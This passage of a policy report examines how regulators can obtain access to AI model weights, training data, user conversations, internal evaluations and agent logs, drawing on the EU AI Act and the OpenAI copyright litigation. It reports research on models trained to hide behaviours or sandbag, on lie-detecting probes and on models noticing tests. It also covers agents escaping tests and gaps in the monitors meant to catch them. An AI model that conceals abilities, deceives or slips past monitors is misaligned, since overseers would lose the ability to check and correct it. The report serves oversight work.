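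Later results were more mixed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. It was a black-box tool, meaning it needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that examined activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the three best black-box tools.

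This is good evidence that an auditor can do a lot with queries, but an ordinary customer can't send the queries used here. The best tool removed the chat format, so that the model continued raw text instead of answering a user, and the third-best wrote the first words of the model's reply for it. A regulator would need the developer to provide an interface that allows this. The investigator was also one of Anthropic's smaller models and often failed to use evidence that its tools had found, so skilled people might get more out of the activations.

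Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested fine-tuning and other methods on models trained to hide their abilities during evaluations. Reading the models' answers did not reliably expose them. Probes on the activations did better but gave false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. It also improved some models that had hidden nothing, so a higher score did not prove concealment. A regulator that mainly needs to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score in either case.

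### How much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho published the most systematic comparison in November 2026. To learn how access trades off against the number of queries and computing power an auditor needs, they varied all three for each of three audit tasks and measured how well the audit went.

The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, to stand in for a human auditor. It received what an auditor with a given level of access would see and produced a verdict. They first gave it only the model's answer, then added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the layer closest to the output. They used the probe's size to represent computing power, and ran each combination of access and probe size 64 times with different random starting points.

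| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | Does the model give one group higher predictions than another on average, and by how much? | Has the developer passed off the answer to another input as the answer to this one? | Did the model lie in this reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
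| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access to internals | Access to one hidden layer |

Deeper access did little to improve estimates of the fairness gap. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

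Results differed for manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer received a query, secretly ran the model on another input and reported that result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. A probe given only the model's prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries improved detection up to about 100 per model.

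A regulator that tests a model through the company's own interface relies on the company to return genuine answers. The company could easily fake an answer, but would have a harder time faking several layers of activations that all fit the question. So internal access is useful even when the regulator cares only about outputs.

In the tests on lies, the researchers used replies from Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, four models with published weights. Giving the probe the hidden layer closest to the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts but one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

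Full access improved the probe's score much more on Mistral than on Gemma, because the probe already scored 0.91 on Gemma using only the text of the replies, compared with 0.78 on Mistral. Even with full access and the most data, the probes were poor at recognising unfamiliar lies, averaging 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on. For one unfamiliar kind, in which a model chose a wrong answer after the user revealed a harmful purpose, they scored about as well as guessing on Llama and Mistral. Deeper access sometimes made the probes worse at recognising unfamiliar lies, probably because they learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

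These experiments are small compared with an audit of a leading model. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input. Researchers trained the lie detectors on replies the model gave after being instructed to deceive, so the detectors may have partly detected the instruction. A probe also cannot generate follow-up questions, and it was trained on labelled examples, which a regulator examining a new model would not have. A better method might achieve more with the same access. The study did not test fine-tuning, source code or possession of the weights, so its results do not show whether a regulator should demand them.

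Regulators have good reason to ask for more than a level of access. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A regulator checking for discrimination may gain more from a large number of queries than from the model's activations. For detecting lies, access to one hidden layer might provide most of the benefit at much less risk than access to the weights. However, the results for Mistral show that a rule based on one model may not suit another.

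### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this on only two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The second ground does not require an earlier request for information, and neither ground requires evidence that the provider has broken the law.

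To examine the model, the Commission sends a request for access that states its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The dialogue is optional, so a company cannot insist on it to delay the request.

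Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code, but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, fills this in. Under its Article 2, access can include:

- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
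- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The list is open-ended, but anything the Commission requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The draft published in March included weights, code and hosting infrastructure, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). All three stayed in after a month of public consultation.

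Article 2 also bars the provider from imposing technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds to stop a company from limiting evaluators to, say, one query a minute. At OpenAI, the invited researchers could not get through the transcripts until the company raised their processing limit tenfold. A regulator with the Commission's power could have required the higher limit in its original demand.

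The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that can read an evaluator's queries can work out what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation, or adjust the model before the next test. But logs also protect the provider. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected to the servers and what they did, because an intruder who stole an evaluator's password would otherwise leave little trace. The Commission could meet both concerns by keeping the record itself and disclosing it if the provider later had reason to suspect a leak.

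The list does not name fine-tuning, although the experiments on hidden abilities suggest that it is one of the most useful things an evaluator can do. When the Commission wants fine-tuning access, it should therefore say so explicitly. It should also state how long access will last. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had about one week.

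The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, under a duty of confidentiality. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and the other organisations that now work inside OpenAI or Anthropic would have to explain those agreements. The rule could count against the people with the most relevant experience, though it does not automatically exclude them.

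By early December 2026, there was no public report of the Commission demanding access to a model under Article 92. The AI Office titled its first requests in August "Simple request for information", though Mätzler did not find them that simple. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after the incidents with escaped agents, a Commission spokesperson publicly pointed out that the Commission could evaluate models. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the questions later sent to OpenAI and Anthropic covered external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it will have the first of the two grounds for an evaluation, provided that the Act covers these incidents.

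To prepare for such work, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Until the office tries to use the power, nobody will know how quickly a reluctant company will comply or whether the office has enough skilled staff to make use of what it gets.

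### Taking a copy or working on the premises

A regulator entitled to examine the weights could copy them to its own computers or examine them where they are. A copy gives it more independence, because the company cannot see the tests, swap the model for a safer one or cut off access halfway through. The regulator can also repeat a test a year later, when the company may have retired the model. With its own copy, a regulator could still have queried the model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face breach.

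A regulator that collected weights from several developers would be an especially attractive target for thieves. It would also need expensive specialised chips to run the models. The weights alone may not reproduce the system that caused the harm, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, instructions and filters around the model. To rebuild that system, the regulator would need much of the developer's software as well.

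American courts have dealt with a similar problem in patent cases, where a company often has to let a competitor's experts read its source code. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for these inspections. Under it, the owner puts the code on a secured computer in a secured room without an internet connection, usually at its lawyers' office. The experts can search and read the code there but cannot copy it onto any device. They can request printouts of the limited portions they need for court filings or expert reports. The owner can watch them, but only to make sure that nobody copies the code.

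The arrangement works because experts can learn what the code does without owning a copy. Examiners don't need to own a copy of the weights to answer most questions about them either. But while experts can read code, weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so examiners have to run programs on them. A review room for weights would therefore need enough computing power to run the model, and examiners would need to bring in their own test software.

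Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Examiners can work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They can also work remotely, through an interface that lets them run almost any test but not copy the weights. In one version, the company gives them a mock model to develop their tests on, then runs the finished tests on the real one. For especially sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing it to only some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

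The weights are easier to protect in such a room because they are so large. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. If examiners could take out at most 10 megabytes of results a day, which is enough for thousands of pages of text, removing the whole model would take about 39 years. Someone could still carry out a valuable secret on a single page, so the company would want to check what leaves, but it should not be able to block a result merely because the result is embarrassing. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

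A serious weakness of working on the premises is that the company controls the machines. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Security-cleared staff at a centre in Oxfordshire could examine Huawei's source code, but the centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that the staff could not confirm it was exactly the code running on British networks. An AI developer could likewise present one set of weights for examination and run another.

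A regulator could reduce this risk by recording a hash of the weights, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The company would keep the weights, under a duty to preserve them, and examiners could check months later that they were examining the same file. They would also have to confirm that the company's servers load that file, which is one reason to include the hosting infrastructure in the demand. These checks would still leave some doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

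The law can therefore treat examining the weights and taking a copy away as separate powers. An ordinary demand would let the regulator run tests, fine-tune a temporary copy on the company's machines and take away the results. To take away a copy of the weights, the regulator would have to show why this was not enough, for example because the company had tampered with the model or was about to destroy it. It would also have to say where it would keep the copy and when it would delete it. The US Senate bill that would require developers to hand over weights on request does not make this distinction. Article 2 of the EU's Regulation refers only to "access to model weights", so developers could dispute whether the Commission may take a copy.

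## Training data and user conversations

American copyright suits have tested compelled access to training data and users' conversations more thoroughly than any regulator has. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers and groups of authors have brought similar cases. The publishers wanted the training data to learn which articles OpenAI had copied, and the logs of users' conversations to learn how often ChatGPT repeated them. By November 2026, the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and awaiting a ruling that could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

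A regulator can learn from these suits how long such access takes, what goes wrong and how judges weigh users' privacy, but it can't assume that its own demands would have the same results. A newspaper can ask only for evidence relevant to its claims, while an agency may have much broader authority. But a government that reads private conversations faces constitutional limits on searches that don't apply to a newspaper. The publishers also knew exactly which text they were looking for, while a regulator looking for signs of danger often won't know what text to search for.

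Much of the detail comes from one side. In July 2026 the publishers filed a partly redacted motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI for how it had handled evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No public report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

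### Inspecting training data

In autumn 2024, a magistrate judge in the authors' California case adopted inspection rules that both sides had agreed on. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the authors' representatives would examine the data in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. The room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to Futurism. Visitors could not bring in electronic devices, and they could take notes but not copy the data. Courts also commonly make each side name its outside experts before those experts see an opponent's most confidential material, so that the opponent can object to, say, a consultant who also works for a rival.

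These rules resemble the ones for reading source code in patent cases. But nobody can read a training dataset of trillions of words, so the inspectors have to search it by computer. A typical search breaks an article into short runs of words, called n-grams, and looks for them in the dataset. As with weights, inspectors in a locked room depend on the company for computing power and permission to install their own software.

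In the New York case, OpenAI said at a September 2024 hearing that it did "not currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. It offered the publishers a room in San Francisco with laptops to search the data, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the two sides to set it up. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent ahead and shut down searches that were still running.

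On 20 November the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names, so the publishers could not use it to show where their articles had ended up. The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested, and said there was no reason to think any files were lost. A regulator could cheaply avoid such a loss by requiring the company to back up inspectors' work every day to a drive that its engineers cannot alter.

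The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI staff on an internal project called Giraffe had already built tools to search the training datasets for the publishers' articles. The name Giraffe had appeared in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. The publishers say they got a proper explanation only in April 2026, when they questioned OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, under oath for a second time. Wang had ordered the second session after finding that Monaco was badly prepared for the first and that OpenAI had wrongly kept him from answering relevant questions.

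OpenAI had told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were requesting. That may be true, since a tool that finds text a model is likely to repeat won't necessarily find every copied article. A regulator could settle the point by asking, before it negotiates any inspection, which searches the company has already run on the data, with what tools and for what purpose. An accurate answer might make inspection in a locked room unnecessary, and the company would clearly be in breach if it answered falsely.

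Little of what the inspectors found in OpenAI's data is public. More came out in authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, where evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle, after the judge ruled that training on books was lawful but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. A search of the training data could show that a book was there, but the authors also needed to know how Anthropic had obtained it. Regulators with similar questions should ask for records of downloads and purchases along with the data. Those records may also survive after the data is deleted. Authors suing OpenAI planned a separate motion over what they call its destruction of book-related data.

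### The public summary and the TRAIN Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act takes a lighter approach, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. In the Commission's template, issued in July 2025, providers list the main public datasets, state whether they licensed data or used their customers' data, and name the most heavily scraped websites, which for a large company means the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

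A newspaper can learn from the summary that a developer scraped its website, but not which articles the developer took or how many times they were used in training. The developer also writes the summary, so the summary is most useful for deciding whom to question. The AI Office can then use Article 91 to ask for the technical documentation, which must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

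The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead give copyright owners their own subpoena. Under the text of the *TRAIN Act* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an owner would swear to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained a generative model on the owner's work. If the paperwork was in order, a court clerk would have to issue the subpoena, without a judge weighing the evidence. The developer would have to hand over either copies of the works or records "sufficient to identify" them "with certainty". That version of the bill is defunct, but senators reintroduced the bill in July 2025.

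If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. AGORA's summary calls this a presumption of infringement, but the bill's text presumes only copying. A developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, which the law allows without permission. For a company that already relies on fair use as its defence, the presumption might do less harm than opening its records.

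Lawmakers could apply the same idea to AI safety. A statute might say that if a developer refuses to let a regulator check whether test questions were in the training data, the regulator may assume they were and disregard the scores. This works when the refusal leaves a single yes-or-no fact in doubt. It would be much less useful for finding out how many users a chatbot had harmed, because a refusal to answer doesn't suggest any particular number.

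### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2024, the publishers asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search them. It compresses conversations for long-term storage, and then only limited details, such as the date, can be searched. OpenAI (2025) explained in a later court filing that it would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every chat that mentioned The New York Times.

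Meanwhile, some conversations were disappearing because users had deleted them or chosen a temporary mode. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI preserve its logs. She refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether the company could segregate the deleted chats or anonymize them. By May she had no clear answer, and in her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

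OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that a few more would add nothing. Wang, however, had suggested that someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversation to avoid trouble, in which case the surviving chats would understate the copying. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld her order on 26 June and called her suggestion a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

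The inference is reasonable, but the order was very broad given that it rested on a hypothetical. It made OpenAI keep the deleted chats of users worldwide to learn about the few who had used them to read newspaper articles for free. OpenAI could have estimated the difference from a random sample of deleted chats, perhaps one in a thousand, with names removed. It keeps recent chats, including those marked for deletion, in searchable form for about 30 days, so it could have drawn such a sample each month.

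OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company still had to keep the chats it had already saved and data from accounts that the publishers had flagged. OpenAI told users in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the remaining duties did not cover conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

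OpenAI's compliance with the May order is in dispute. The publishers allege that it kept deleting logs after the order, including more than a million of the conversations they had chosen to examine. In February 2026, Wang described "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with" as an open issue.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In August 2025 they chose the conversations from a list of dates and similar details, and OpenAI began to unpack them and remove information that identified users.

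In October the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI wanted to search it for terms connected with the publishers and produce only the matches. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations. They had earlier estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were likely to be relevant, or between 200 and 1,200 in this sample. OpenAI argued that it would be exposing millions of strangers' private conversations, about their love letters, immigration status or finances, to provide a tiny fraction that was relevant. In a letter to the court, the publishers called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

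Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 10 November. She said the company had not explained why removing identities and restricting access would fail to protect users. She also pointed to a California case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the court had never weighed the privacy of the people in it. Wang refused to reconsider. OpenAI then appealed to Stein and also contested an order to give the same conversations to the authors, according to its *Memorandum of Law* (2025).

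Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported. He thought Wang had protected users adequately by cutting tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, having OpenAI remove identities, and relying on an existing order that limited who could see them. Stein found the privacy interest weaker than in a case OpenAI had cited about secretly wiretapped phone calls, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also said OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

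The judges rejected the search-term proposal partly because conversations without copied text could also matter. OpenAI's fair-use defence depends on what people mostly use ChatGPT for, and the matches alone can't show that. Search terms would also miss a reply that repeated an article without naming the newspaper. These are good reasons to let someone other than OpenAI search the sample, but weaker reasons to let the data leave OpenAI's computers, because the publishers' experts could have searched all 20 million conversations in a secure room. After the trouble with the training data, however, the publishers had little reason to want another secure room.

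OpenAI had delivered the sample on 15 December with over 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool it had modified to remove more than usual. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that it still hid the names and web addresses of their own newspapers, which they needed to search for.

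The publishers also say the sample was no longer the one they had chosen. OpenAI had replaced the deleted conversations, and another 731,402 that it said it had lost to a processing error, with different ones. The publishers say these changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles on the web.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described them as "recently discovered", with privacy protections still to be negotiated. The publishers say that OpenAI had held 78 million of these since June 2023, with identities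 already removed. If so, OpenAI spent months preparing 20 million conversations while it held a larger set that was nearly ready. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the larger set had been available to them since April 2025, on the machine they used to inspect training data.

The older set would not have fully replaced the sample, because it predates the filter and, according to the publishers, contains no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles. But the publishers could have started work on it two years earlier.

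### Choosing between a search, a sample and a copy

Like the publishers, a regulator can search records where they are, take a sample, have the company remove identities, or take a full copy. It can also combine these options. The right choice depends on what the regulator wants to know.

| Question | Records | Suitable access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the training data contain illegal images? | Training data | A search in place for known images | Images that nobody has catalogued |
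| Which protected works did the developer copy? | Training data and download records | A search in place for matching text | Data that the developer has deleted |
| Had the model already seen the test questions? | Training data | A search in place that the developer cannot watch | Paraphrases and translations |
| How often does the product harm its users? | Conversations | A random sample without names | Rare harms, and chats that users deleted |
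| What happened to one particular user? | That user's conversations | A full copy, with the user's or family's consent or a court order | Anything said outside the product |

Searching the dataset where it is stored is almost the only acceptable way to check for images of child abuse, because a regulator that copied the dataset would also copy any illegal images in it. Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known images, and a computer can look for matches without anyone viewing a picture. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method in 2023 on LAION-5B, a public list of links to images that developers had used for training, and found more than a thousand confirmed cases. An inspector could run the same check on a private dataset and take away only a count and a list of file names.

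Test questions need more secrecy. If a developer has trained a model on the questions in a safety test, a good score may reflect only memorized answers. A regulator can search the training data for the questions, but a developer that sees the search terms could train the next model on them. Inspectors' searches therefore need the same protection from logging that the Commission has when it evaluates a model.

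The rarer a harm to users is, the more conversations a regulator needs to sample. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a regulator needs about 300,000 random conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Many harms are more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, so 100,000 random messages would include around 50. The estimate also shows that OpenAI can classify conversations by topic on its own systems. A regulator could have OpenAI run its classifier there, then read a few hundred flagged conversations and a few hundred unflagged ones to see how often the classifier was wrong.

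Removing names protects users less than it seems to, because people describe themselves in what they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and within days reporters at The New York Times identified a Georgia woman from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot are longer and often more personal, so even when names are removed, a regulator should restrict who reads them and set a date for destroying them.

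Removing too much can also destroy the evidence, as the redacted sample showed. A regulator could first ask for a thousand processed conversations and check that they still contain the details it needs. It will often need to know which conversations belong to the same person, because a user who becomes delusional over several weeks may have no single conversation that looks alarming. The company can keep a user's conversations linked by replacing the user's name with a random code, although linking them makes it easier to work out who the person is.

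A full copy puts the most people at risk. In another copyright case, a court ordered an AI developer to produce a training dataset and told the parties to file a new security plan under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Handing over a full copy may be tolerable for a dataset of published works. For conversations, a regulator could demand full copies only for individual users who have been harmed, or when the company has deleted records or interfered with an inspection.

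## Internal evaluations, agent logs and staff messages

Training data and conversations show what went into a model and how people use it, but not what its developer knew about the risks. General Motors, for example, sold cars for years with a weak ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Testing one of the cars could have revealed the weak switch, but it took the company's files to show that an engineer had approved a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number, and that staff had known of cars stalling for nearly a decade before the 2014 recall.

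AI models can have similar histories. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic mistakenly rewarded a model, in 8 percent of training episodes, partly for what it wrote in its private reasoning. Such rewards can teach a model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of that reasoning. Nobody could have discovered the error by testing only the finished model. Anthropic itself disclosed the error. A regulator has to ask for a company's own tests, agent logs and staff messages to learn about errors the company has not disclosed, when its managers heard of them and what they decided.

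### Internal evaluations

Companies tend to publish the tests that went well. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues traced 74 antidepressant trials that drug makers had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 others, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA considered only 51 percent of all 74 positive.

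AI developers can also choose which test results to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. A demand should therefore cover every test on a given subject, including those the company abandoned, repeated or left out of its published report.

It should also cover the settings, because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how staff tested it. A model that failed a hacking task on the one attempt staff made might have succeeded if they had tried 100 times. For each test, the regulator needs to know:

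- which version of the model staff tested, and whether its safety filters were on
- what tools, time and computing power the model had
- how many attempts staff made, and how they counted a success
- who or what graded the answers, since developers often use another model as the grader
- where the raw transcripts are

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and results from the last one can mislead. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one phase of training. They warn that some worrying behaviour can become visible midway through training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning, even though the tendency remains. A regulator with results from earlier checkpoints can see the rise and ask the developer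 what happened next.

Even a complete set of scores does not show why a company released a model. The regulator should also ask for the documents given to the people who made the decision, the threshold they applied, any objections, and any change to the threshold after the scores came in. It should check what the tests could detect as well. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe problem in a model called Hacker-Opus, but the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator with only the automated results would have thought the model had passed.

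### Agent logs and monitoring alerts

Logs record what agents did in ordinary work, where they may behave differently than in a test. Raw transcripts are better evidence than summaries, which leave out whatever the writer thought unimportant. But as the METR and Redwood investigation showed, even one incident can produce more text than a team of people can read. A regulator could routinely check a random sample of transcripts from each kind of work and ask for complete sets only after an incident.

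Developers also use AI models to monitor their agents and raise alerts, but this can fail at several points. The monitor may not cover the activity, or may fail to recognise the danger. A later filter may discard the alert, or a person may read it too late to prevent harm. Charnock and colleagues found evidence of weaknesses at more than one of these points. For example, METR's test at Anthropic showed that the monitoring missed work that agents had delegated to other agents. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the stages where software summarises alerts and people review them.

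A log of alerts covers only monitored activity, so the regulator also needs to know what the monitoring leaves out. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. However, the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents escaped, and those tests were among the work that most needed monitoring.

A useful demand would ask for coverage figures for each kind of work, the rules that exempt some of it, incident reports, and records of who gave agents new permissions. It would also ask for every alert, including those the software discarded, with the time it was raised, the time a person reviewed it and the outcome. From those times, a regulator could work out how long an agent could have kept acting before anyone reviewed the alert.

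### Staff messages

Formal documents usually give the final decision and the official reasons for it. Staff messages can show that an engineer disagreed, that a manager had a test rerun until it passed, or that nobody read the report. Messages are also the most intrusive of these records and the easiest to misread. A line such as "this thing is going to kill us" may be a safety warning, a complaint about a deadline or a joke. A regulator should therefore ask for whole threads and give the people who wrote them a chance to explain.

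A demand can keep the volume of messages manageable by naming the staff it covers, such as the people who ran a test, the manager who received the result, the person in charge of safety and the executives who approved the release. The regulator first has to find out who they were. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a developer's information into four kinds, from organisation charts and policies to evaluations and logs. The charts and policies reveal few secrets, so a regulator can request them early and use them to decide whom to name.

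Gomez and colleagues also propose that developers set up internal audit teams that report directly to the board, as banks and listed companies commonly do. Where a developer has such a team, the team's reports are worth requesting before staff messages, because the auditors have already compared the company's policies with what its employees do.

Staff at AI companies also consult AI models about their work. An engineer may now ask the company's own assistant, instead of a colleague, whether a test result looks worrying, and a manager may have it draft the case for releasing a model. A demand that defines communications as messages between people will miss these exchanges.

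### Duties to create, keep and preserve records

A document demand can produce only records that already exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions about models that companies use themselves, such as what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how long models usually work without human direction. These are good questions, but a company that has never measured these things can truthfully reply that it has no figures. METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track even the computing power they use internally.

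The law can require companies to create records, keep them for a fixed time, and stop deleting them when an investigation is likely (a preservation duty).

| Duty | When it applies | What an AI developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Create records | Whenever the activity takes place | Run a specified test, and write down its settings, its results and the decision that followed |
| Keep records | For a fixed period after their creation | Store agent logs and work messages, for example for three years |
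| Preserve records | From when an investigation is foreseeable | Switch off automatic deletion for everyone involved, even for records that are past their normal period |

A preservation duty alone cannot recover logs deleted before it took effect. If a company deletes agent logs after 30 days and an outside victim discovers an attack after 60, the logs from the day of the attack are already gone, even if the company stops deleting at once. A duty to keep logs for a year would have preserved those logs.

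Storage is rarely a good reason to refuse to keep records. A transcript of a million tokens takes about 4 megabytes, so 250,000 of them would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Privacy is a better reason for limits, since logs can contain customers' data and messages can contain details of employees' lives. Lawmakers could set a short retention period for routine logs and a longer one for evaluations, incidents and release decisions.

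Companies can also dispute when an investigation became foreseeable. A statute could prevent many of these disputes by naming the events that trigger the duty to preserve records, such as a serious incident, a formal complaint from an employee or a letter from the regulator. It should limit the duty to records connected with the event, because a broad duty can affect many uninvolved people, as the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations did.

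### Google's deleted chats

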